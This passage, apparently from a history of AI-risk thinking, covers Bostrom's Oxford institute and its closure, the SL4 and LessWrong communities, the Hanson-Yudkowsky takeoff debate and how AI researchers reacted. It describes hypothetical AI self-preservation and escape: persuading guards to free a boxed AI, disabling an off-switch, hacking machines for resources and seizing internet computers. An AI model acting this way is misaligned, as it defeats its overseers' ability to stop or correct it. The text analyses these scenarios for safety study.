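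Bostrom suggested a partial remedy. People could avoid defining the goal in detail by asking the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, greater intelligence and a very long time to think about it. This is close to the coherent extrapolated volition that Yudkowsky proposed a year later. Bostrom spent only a few sentences on it and did not discuss how to combine the judgements of people who disagree.

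He also doubted that people could keep such a machine locked up, since it might persuade its guards to release it. He cited Yudkowsky's role-plays as "preliminary experimental evidence". A few games between people are weak evidence about a superintelligence, though they suggest that a determined person can persuade a guard who intends to refuse.

Despite these dangers, Bostrom wanted superintelligence "as soon as possible", though "with great care". He assumed that somebody would eventually build it, so people would have to face its risk anyway. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, he wanted it to come before nanotechnology so that it could help control nanotechnology's dangers. For example, nanotechnology might carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence 30 per cent. If superintelligence came first and removed the risk from nanotechnology, humanity would have a 70 per cent chance of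 surviving. If nanotechnology came first, the chance would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent.

But if hurrying raises the machine's risk from 30 to 50 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 50 per cent and waiting is better. The break-even point in this example is a risk of 44 per cent. Bostrom gave no figures, and his conclusion depends on how much safety a hurried project would lose. It also depends on nanotechnological weapons arriving soon, as did Yudkowsky's plan of 2000.

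### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom had moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. There he learned that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and writer on the future, was planning to pay for research on the coming century. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom heard this from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in improving human abilities, and made his case to the university's fundraising office. Staff liked to say that he won Martin over at a dinner, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

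Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, then its largest gift. A small part of this funded the Future of Humanity Institute, initially for three years. An early web page gave the institute's aim as "to become humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects", with particular attention to how technology might change human beings. The statement did not mention AI.

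The best source on what followed is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist and fellow Extropian, arrived in January 2006 and stayed until the institute closed. He calls his account an oral history and warns that it is biased and incomplete. He says Martin's school gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or less than £190,000 a year. In its early years the institute had three paid researchers besides Bostrom, about as many people as the Singularity Institute had doing research in 2010.

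The institute had to raise part of its funding through other work. Its first large project, from 2006 to 2008, was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement, in which the Oxford researchers examined ways of improving memory and thinking. A workshop in 2007 led to a report on whole brain emulation, another name for uploading. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that some of this work was done more to satisfy grants than to further the institute's own aims.

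He is less consistent about AI. In one chapter he calls it a major focus "since the earliest days", but in another he says that although members had discussed its dangers for years, it was not yet a core part of their academic research. The second account fits the dates better. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book.

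Armstrong had already written a short technical report for the institute in 2010 on what he called utility indifference. An AI might expect to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of being switched off, disabling the switch is worth 10 units to it. Armstrong proposed altering the AI's goals so that a shutdown would count for exactly as much as carrying on. The AI would then gain nothing by disabling the switch, and people could still stop it if its other goals turned out badly. It would also have no reason to keep the switch working, so people would have to maintain the switch themselves.

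Because the institute was part of a university, Bostrom's researchers had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and professors from outside the institute sat on its hiring panels. Sandberg says that the rules later made it practically impossible to hire people without a conventional academic career. Yudkowsky, who had left school early and taught himself, would have stood little chance of a post, but he and Bostrom still wrote a chapter together for a Cambridge handbook. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses safety, the moral standing of machines, and how to ensure that machines more intelligent than people use their abilities for good. Ough regards their collaboration as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas symbolically entered academia, although Bostrom had been citing them in papers since 2002.

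### "Global Catastrophic Risks"

In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book covered more than existential risk. In their introduction the editors said that a disaster with 10,000 deaths would not qualify as a global catastrophe, but one with 10 million would, even if part of the world escaped. This scope let them include specialists on asteroids, nuclear war and epidemics alongside writers on nanotechnology and totalitarian government. Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on errors of judgement about risk and another on AI, which included the smiling-faces example.

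The book placed AI among the risks from unintended consequences, separate from hostile acts such as nuclear terrorism. This matched the Singularity Institute's view that the danger lay in a mistake by people who meant well. Yudkowsky's argument now appeared in a volume from a leading academic press, where scientists interested in other risks, such as supervolcanoes, might find it. Publication there made the argument more respectable but added no new evidence, since the AI chapter relied on reasoning alone, while the chapters on asteroids could cite craters and counts of near misses.

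Bostrom's institute also held a conference under the same title in Oxford that July. Yudkowsky spoke, and AI was one of several topics. Sandberg and Bostrom handed out an informal questionnaire, and the median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. For extinction caused by superintelligent AI the median was 5 per cent, the same as for nanotechnological weapons and five times the figure for nuclear war. People who travel to a conference on catastrophes are likely to worry about them more than most, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the answers with caution. Still, AI had become one of the respondents' leading concerns.

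Sandberg considers the book and the conference among the institute's main early achievements, because they brought together people who each studied a single danger and had no common field. A similar institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, started at Cambridge in 2012. Its founding executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator.

### The closure in 2024

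The institute lasted nineteen years. Direct funding from the Oxford Martin School ended in 2012, according to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, though Sandberg records another £1.2 million through one of the school's programmes up to 2014. Money became plentiful after Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. In 2018 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy granted the institute £13.3 million, and the donation behind the grant was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff.

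The Future of Humanity Institute could not spend all of its funding. Sandberg says the faculty had too little administrative capacity to handle the hiring, and from 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. The institute's AI governance research group left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

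In its statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, printed in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution, but gave no reason for closing the institute.

The staff blamed the administration. Bostrom spoke of "administrative headwinds" and pressure to conform, and Sandberg of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after everyone had approved it. Sandberg also blamed the institute itself, writing that it had neglected university politics, had several times badly misjudged how its messages would sound to the rest of the university, and had kept its informal habits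 after growing too large for them.

Critics outside the university pointed to the institute's ideas and reputation. *Cherwell* quoted the philosopher Émile Torres, who called the institute's outlook a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids". The paper also recalled that a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996 had become public about fifteen months before the closure, and that he had apologised. The email's exposure cannot explain the freeze, which began in 2020. It may have counted against the institute when the faculty decided about the contracts in 2023, but neither the university nor the staff gave it as a reason.

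### The transhumanist groups and the Lifeboat Foundation

Bostrom had helped to start two other organisations, and neither did much about the goals of AI. The World Transhumanist Association mainly defended people's freedom to improve their bodies and minds. Its founding declaration supported the well-being of all sentient beings, including "artificial intellects", but did not address how an AI should treat people. The association helped the Singularity Institute mainly by giving it an audience at the TransVision conferences.

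In 2004 Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which focused on the politics and ethics of human enhancement. The institute took over the journal that had published Bostrom's 2002 paper, and Oxford's archive now lists the institute as the paper's publisher, although it did not exist in 2002. It published little on AI goals in the 2000s.

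Warnings about technology never fitted easily into an association devoted to human enhancement, and some transhumanists disliked the idea of existential risk altogether. In 2015 a contributor to the website of the ethics institute, the IEET, found Bostrom's version of it "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because it treated risk as a threat and ignored what people might gain from radical change. The contributor also thought a disaster was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it.

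Eric Klien started the Lifeboat Foundation in Nevada in 2002 to protect humanity from every technological catastrophe. It organised its plans as "shields", one for each danger, including asteroids, engineered diseases and nanotechnology. The AIShield was meant to guard against "unfriendly AI", a phrase the foundation took from the Singularity Institute. The foundation gathered a very large board of advisers and publicised other people's ideas, but there is little sign that the AIShield led it to do its own research on an AI's goals.

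The foundation also hoped for self-sufficient settlements in space as a last refuge. These might save some people from a plague or an asteroid, but they would be much less useful against a hostile superintelligence, which could also build spacecraft. Joy had made this point about robots in 2000.

### Goertzel's conferences

Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute aimed to bring together people who wanted to build an AGI. They had few other places to present their work. The institute held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006. The first conference on AGI met at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and the conference has met regularly since.

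Most of the papers were about how to build an AGI, but the Memphis meeting added a workshop on ethics and the future, and its proceedings contain one of the decade's best-known arguments about AI goals, Steve Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives". Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot would resist being switched off, because it could not play chess while off. It would also try to get more computing power and money, since both would improve its game, and it might break into other machines to get them. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about convergent subgoals in 2001, but Omohundro presented it to the people who were trying to build AGI.

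The conferences therefore spread the warning a little further while helping the builders a good deal more.

### OpenCog

In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped to fund OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build an AGI. Goertzel, the institute's director of research since 2007, started it. Much of the software came from his company Novamente, and the institute paid to turn it into a public project.

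Goertzel did not expect a single method to produce general intelligence, so OpenCog combined several that shared a memory. The memory was a network of items, each representing a concept, a statement or a small program. Each item had numbers for how likely it was to be true, how much evidence supported that estimate, and how much attention it deserved at the moment. One part of the program drew uncertain conclusions from these items. Another evolved new programs by varying old ones and keeping those that worked best. Goertzel hoped each part would help when another got stuck.

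OpenCog chose actions by looking for links between a situation, an action and a goal. A virtual dog, for example, might learn that when its owner is holding a ball, sitting down earns praise 80 per cent of the time. If praise is one of its goals and it sees the ball, it has a reason to sit. Subgoals get their value in a similar way in *Creating Friendly AI*, but OpenCog's developers could enter any top-level goals they liked.

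The institute had reasonable grounds for supporting the project. Researchers might learn more about safety from a working system than from theory, and paying for the project gave the institute some influence over it. The support also fitted the institute's mission at the time and Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 to give away the core of an AI program.

The institute's support for OpenCog contradicted its warnings. If OpenCog had a real chance of succeeding, the institute was helping to give the code to anyone who wanted it, including careless developers. If not, the money would have been better spent on something else. Goertzel could avoid this dilemma because he expected an AGI to develop slowly, but Yudkowsky could not, because he expected a hard takeoff.

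The arrangement lasted about two years. Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010, and OpenCog did not obviously fit that year's mission statement.

The separation was not caused by a failure of the software, which was far from general intelligence and still is. In October 2010 Goertzel explained on his blog why he rejected what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. He continued OpenCog without the institute's support, but still met people who were worried about AI. In December 2012 the AGI conference was held in Oxford, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute followed it with its own conference on what AGI might do to the world.

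## Mailing lists and blogs as places of recruitment and argument

The Singularity Institute had no university to supply it with students, and until 2004 it had one full-time employee. It found many of its volunteers, staff and donors among people who already argued about the future of AI online, first on a mailing list called SL4 and later on two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

### SL4

SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling ideas about the future are. He ran the list, and Timelines dates its first message to 6 February 2000, almost six months before the institute was incorporated. He had already tried to improve on the Extropians' list in 1999 with his Singularitarians list. In that list's charter, *LIST*, he reported a repeated complaint that the Extropians spent too little time on what to do now.

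Yudkowsky kept SL4 to its subject. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which announced the list's first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list and said that advanced topics were usually preferred there to "rehashing the basics". This policy spared regular members from explaining the intelligence explosion to every newcomer, but it discouraged people who doubted the basics. Some critics persisted, including Hibbard, who argued with Yudkowsky about regulation in 2003. Members also debated whether to develop a seed AI as open-source software and how the institute should deal with journalists.

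The institute used the list to announce its campaigns and appointments, and some members contributed to its work. In April 2004 Emerson announced on the list that Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, was the new advocacy director. Carl Shulman played the guard in one of Yudkowsky's role-plays about a confined AI in August 2005, and later co-wrote the institute's 2010 paper on catastrophic risks. Rolf Nelson, who used SL4 to propose a way of deterring a hostile AI, was one of the sponsors of the fund drive that the institute opened in December 2009.

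### Why Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning

The institute had less success finding programmers. In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote a page for applicants called "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer". The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes it at length. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not hold "reckless youth" against anyone. He said he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away", because the right people would need only a hint.

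A page like this puts off capable people who doubt themselves, while overconfident people apply anyway. By December 2009 the institute had noticed that it was losing capable applicants to self-doubt. Salamon (2009) wrote in a recruitment notice, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, that more than one brilliant person had not contacted the institute for fear of not being good enough. She added, "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it."

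In April 2003 Yudkowsky had mentioned another way of attracting programmers, a book on the theory and practice of rationality. He had come to think that people rejected his conclusions about AI because they made ordinary mistakes long before they reached the subject. One such mistake is scope insensitivity, caring about as much for a few victims as for very many. Someone who would give the same £20 to save one child or a thousand will see little point in slightly lowering the risk of extinction. About 6.8 billion people were alive in 2009, so lowering that risk by one in a million would have saved 6,800 lives on average. A reader who does not do this multiplication will prefer a charity with a more touching cause.

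In *Rationality*, an essay for LessWrong, Yudkowsky recalled that after years of "bogging down" he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". He admitted this was a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site but thought many other causes would benefit too, from atheism to the legalisation of marijuana.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The institute sponsored it, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of it. They had known each other's views for years, and in September 1998 both contributed to an e-mail discussion of Vinge's singularity. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen messages from that discussion, which considered, among other questions, whether people could understand minds far more intelligent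 than their own.

Yudkowsky published several hundred essays on the blog, and his readers came to call them the Sequences. Most explained probability, evidence and common errors of judgement, but some, including "Magical Categories" and "My Naturalistic Awakening", were about AI. A reader could follow them for months for their advice on clear thinking before reaching the argument about AI.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, using his old essays as its first material. Members could publish posts and vote one another's up or down, so readers did much of the moderating that Yudkowsky had done on SL4. Discussion moved there too. The cryptographer Wei Dai, for instance, wrote on the Extropians' list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. By 2011 a long-standing SL4 member estimated that LessWrong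 was about a thousand times as active as the old list and proposed closing the list.

In February 2010 Yudkowsky also began publishing a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. Four of the larger donors of 2013 told the institute they had first heard of it through the novel.

### The visiting fellows

In an account of its achievements by 2009, quoted by Timelines, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered it there. The institute gave no number and had an interest in showing donors that its website worked, but other evidence is consistent with its claim. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong members lived and worked together in a large house in Santa Clara, California, under the institute's auspices.

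Salamon invited more people that December, on a rolling basis. She wanted applicants who could get things done, aspired to rationality and cared passionately about reducing existential risk. She also favoured people with experience of management, law or web design, and people unlike the typical LessWrong member. The institute offered a room, meals and, if necessary, an air fare. Fellows could work on decision theory, write popular articles, improve LessWrong's wiki or edit *The Uncertain Future*, a website that let visitors combine their estimates into a forecast. They could also write academic papers on how fast an AI might improve and which goals it might easily acquire.

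In a conversation that Open Philanthropy published, the institute told GiveWell that by February 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month. At that rate it would cost $180,000 a year, nearly a fifth of the institute's 2011 income. Some fellows received $1,500 a month on top of their board, while Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year. The programme was a cheap way to try out many people, but it mostly suited those who were young or could manage without a salary.

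### The debate over a sudden takeoff

In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about "foom", their term for an AI improving itself so quickly that the project that built it would overtake the rest of the world. If this can happen, everyone's future depends on the goals of one machine. If many AIs develop together, each has to trade with the others and can be checked by them, so a mistake in one matters less. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the institute's later edition of the exchange, also includes guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller.

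Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool. Companies use tools to make better tools, and sometimes the tools in a group improve one another especially fast. UberTool plans to develop such a group in secret and sell almost nothing until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

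Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have prevented this, because a good tool needs a few large insights and thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do better.

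Hanson then listed fifteen conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if success depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if competitors can copy one another, use common standards or need one another's products. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, which he put down mainly to ideas leaking from one group to another.

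Yudkowsky accepted the list but added several conditions, giving most weight to "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse saves an engineer time without improving the engineer's brain, whereas a better AI can do the next round of research itself. He thought this and the advantages that winners accumulate explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists. An AI that seized badly defended computers on the internet could then keep its rivals off them. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools.

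Yudkowsky had given a simple version of his argument in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so any number of doublings takes less than four years. The result depends on each doubling needing the same amount of research. If each needs twice as much research as the one before, every doubling takes two years and there is no explosion.

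Even a project that improved very quickly would not get far ahead if others could copy its improvements. Suppose a project and its rivals start out equally capable, and the project improves by 20 per cent a month while the rivals improve by 10 per cent. Without copying, the project is 2.8 times as capable as its rivals after a year and 23 times as capable after three. If the rivals also close half of the remaining gap every month by copying, its lead never exceeds about 8 per cent. Yudkowsky's argument therefore required both that a project's improvements greatly sped up further improvement and that few of them leaked to rivals, while Hanson needed only one of these premises to be false.

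Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, yet only humans have gone to the Moon, so a few design changes may have enormous effects. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* he compared this to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 others, the reaction dies out, but at 1.0006 it grows until something stops it. Hanson put more weight on accumulated knowledge. In his post "I Heart Cyc" he praised Douglas Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by entering a huge number of facts. Such knowledge takes a long time to gather, and competitors can share or buy it.

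The two men debated again in June 2011, in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Neither persuaded the other. In a later statement, quoted in a hostile wiki's article, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hanson said he expected machines eventually to surpass people at nearly every mental task, and perhaps to speed up economic growth greatly. He rejected only a "local explosion", in which a project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than one person to being able to take over. A blogger at the economics website Econlib agreed that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

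### The evidence in 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

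It is much less clear that this help feeds on itself. If it did so strongly, each year's progress should be larger than the last. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. But its September 2026 analysis of the same index found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, although AI's share of the work grew enormously in that time. Spending also grew, so extra computers may account for much of the progress. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* that the four companies planned to invest far more than the previous year's $410 billion.

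One explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the research. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project is only 1.8 times as fast. Kirgis and colleagues tested the remaining part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

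This evidence favours Hanson so far, but it covers only a few months of heavy use, and the figures do not yet include a model trained with the help of today's AI. A steadily rising index can also hide acceleration if its later points are harder to gain.

Several companies are close together in model ability. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's best model scored 58 in September 2026 (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for a model that anyone can download (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). Amodei's essay of that month likewise described recursive self-improvement as starting "across the industry".

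Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky quite foresaw today's AI industry. Its few leading companies spend more than any small team could raise, which makes Yudkowsky's lone project look unlikely. But companies do keep some of their strongest models for their own use, as UberTool would have done, and if the feedback became much stronger, a few months' lead could matter more than it does now. Yudkowsky has since conceded that modern AI became more capable and more general much earlier than he had described to Hanson. He still expects a rapid takeoff once AI is well above the best human minds.

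### Was it a closed circle?

Newcomers to LessWrong learned how to reason from Yudkowsky's essays, and those who came to agree with him about AI voted on one another's posts. Some joined his institute, where their work included writing more posts. A group like this can become very confident without meeting an informed opponent, and can come to treat disagreement as a sign of poor reasoning.

One critic made the charge on LessWrong itself, in the thread *Are you aware of another online community where people more rational than LWers gather?* He thought that its members talked about AI less rationally than almost any technical community talked about its own subject, and that only forums on alternative energy, UFOs or conspiracy theories were as bad. He gave no examples, so the comparison is hard to assess, but specialists sometimes reacted in the same way. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* describes conversations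 with researchers in machine learning, the field that builds programs which learn from data. One of them considered the 2003 recruitment page the work of a crank, and thought the same of everything connected with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky and MIRI* also reports that Yudkowsky, when asked about the page, did not retract it and regarded it much as a scientist regards an old paper that the field has moved past.

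Supporters conceded some of the criticism. The reply in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* accepted that the institute had no one with a doctorate on its staff and was poorly integrated with academia. It pointed to exceptions such as Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student at Rutgers University working on existential risk, who said that talking to the institute's staff had greatly helped his academic work. Yudkowsky also blamed universities, arguing that they reward safe projects that lead to publications, so academics avoid important problems that look confusing or disreputable. This may explain why few academics worked on Friendly AI, but it doesn't show that the institute's own answers were right.

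The debate with Hanson is better evidence that the circle was not closed. Yudkowsky argued for weeks with a well-informed opponent in front of his own readers, and the institute later published both sides. But Hanson was hardly an outsider. He had discussed the Singularity with Yudkowsky since 1998 and accepted that machines would surpass people, so he never challenged that premise.

The forums also took time that might have gone into research. The same reply admitted that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of the work on Friendly AI, with some help from the young mathematician Marcello Herreshoff, and that the blogs and his book had occupied him for several years. It added in defence that he wrote them partly to recruit a larger team. In February 2011 the institute was still telling GiveWell that its "evangelism" was groundwork for building such a team "in the future".

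## How AI researchers and a charity evaluator responded

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, was an economist. A few AI researchers had spoken at the Singularity Summits, but most in the field had never said publicly what they thought of the institute's argument. Outsiders had to guess whether the experts had good reasons for ignoring the danger or had not considered it.

### The panel on long-term AI futures

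In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research, set up a panel to study the field's long-term effects on society. Public anxiety was one reason. AAAI asked the members to separate myths from "potential realities" and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines, or policies limiting what autonomous systems could do. AAAI also asked them to study machines that might equal or surpass human intelligence.

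Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 23 other members, including the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was on the panel.

After several months of e-mails and phone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They had recently paused such research because it was advancing so quickly, whereas AI researchers often complained that their field was advancing too slowly.

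Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the results that August in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Panel members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. They still valued research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was.

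The chairs gave no argument for the panel's scepticism. The closest they came was remarking that progress in AI had been "relatively graceful", which may be a reason to expect human-level machines late but is little evidence of what such machines would do. Reassuring the public was also premature while some members thought the likelihood of an intelligence explosion still needed technical study. The chairs traced the fear of losing control mainly to novels and films about robots, and did not discuss the institute's version, in which a machine does harm by pursuing exactly the goal people gave it.

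The panel's work on near-term dangers has held up better. Members discussed malicious software that could learn about its victims over a long period, legal liability when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings.

The *New York Times* headlined its article of 25 July 2009 "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Two days later *New Scientist* published one headlined "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" Both articles appeared before the interim report, and their headlines made the panel seem much more worried than it was.

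In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel's members had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. He wrote that about five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear reasonably well. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described the panel as the origin of a much longer study, which he started at Stanford.

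### Machine ethics

An academic field that its researchers called machine ethics already studied how to make machines behave well. Wallach and Allen (2009) reported on the panel in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their blog about "artificial moral agents". Wendell Wallach, who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, and the philosopher Colin Allen had just published a book on the subject, *Moral Machines*.

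Most of its researchers were thinking about programs with limited jobs. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote a program to advise health workers whose patients refuse treatment. It weighed the benefit of the treatment, the harm of going without it and the patient's right to choose, and learned how to weigh them from cases on which ethicists agreed. Other researchers worked on rules for armed robots.

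If the Andersons' program gives bad advice, a health worker can ignore it and the programmers can add another case. The Singularity Institute was asking what goals to give a machine that would rewrite itself until nobody could overrule it. Such a machine would also face choices that no ethicist had considered, so agreement about familiar cases might not guide it.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) made the institute's case to machine ethicists in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics, which studies how the brain makes choices, to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended theories of value based on what people would want under ideal conditions, much as Yudkowsky had in 2004. Machine ethicists could fairly reply that they had working programs whose mistakes they could study, and that the institute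 had none.

### The standard textbook

The institute received its most prominent academic recognition in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig of Google. Universities around the world taught from the book, and its third edition, published in December 2009, included the end of the human race among the possible risks of AI.

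Russell and Norvig described three ways in which an AI might do great harm. It might misjudge its situation, as when a missile defence system mistakes something harmless for an attack. Its designers might give it the wrong goal. If they told it to minimise human suffering, it might kill everyone, because people always find some way to suffer. Or it might develop behaviour that nobody intended as it learns, which Russell and Norvig considered the most serious case. In discussing this case, they introduced Good's intelligence explosion and Omohundro's argument that even a chess program might be dangerous.

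They then summarised Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. The designers would therefore need a system of checks and balances, and goals that stay friendly as the machine changes.

By Yudkowsky's count, Russell and Norvig's textbook covered Friendly AI and the risks of AI in three and a half of its more than 1,000 pages. They reported his proposal without saying that it would work. But they gave many students the argument about goals that is missing from the AAAI panel's report.

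### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel gave the most detailed criticism by someone trying to build an AGI. In October 2010, in an essay that the IEET website republished, he wrote that he had never found a clear argument for the institute's "Scary Idea" and had to construct one himself. He came up with four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
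- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon stop respecting them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and people could not stop it.
- A hard takeoff would probably end badly unless someone had proved beforehand that the AI was Friendly.

Goertzel found the premise about random minds plausible but doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust because they had changed throughout history and taken many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after a machine had clearly shown general intelligence equal to that of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He also argued that showing that a frightening outcome is possible does not show that it is likely.

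Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a real machine safe, for reasons much like those he and Joel Pitt gave in 2012. He thought his own design, GOLEM, came closer to being provably safe than anything the Singularity Institute had published, but GOLEM needed far too much computing power to build.

Goertzel therefore wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and use that evidence to decide what to do next, which might be to pause. He also thought delay would do harm, since an advanced AGI could cure diseases. When some readers told him that building an AGI without proof of safety amounted to mass murder, he replied that refusing to build one would be killing his grandmother.

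The institute had answers to several of these points. The changes in human values that Goertzel mentioned all took place among people with similar brains, so they don't show what would happen to a machine that started with only an approximation of those values. Toddlers may also be a poor guide to AI, because an AI that cannot yet do much harm may behave well for reasons that no longer hold once it can. Yudkowsky had made this point to Hibbard in 2006.

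Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he had never regarded proof as a guarantee. He thought an AI would certainly fail without a proof that it would keep its goals while rewriting itself, and that such a proof might make success possible. This answers the charge that he wanted certainty, but not Goertzel's main complaint, that the institute had not shown why an AI without a proof would be so likely to fail.

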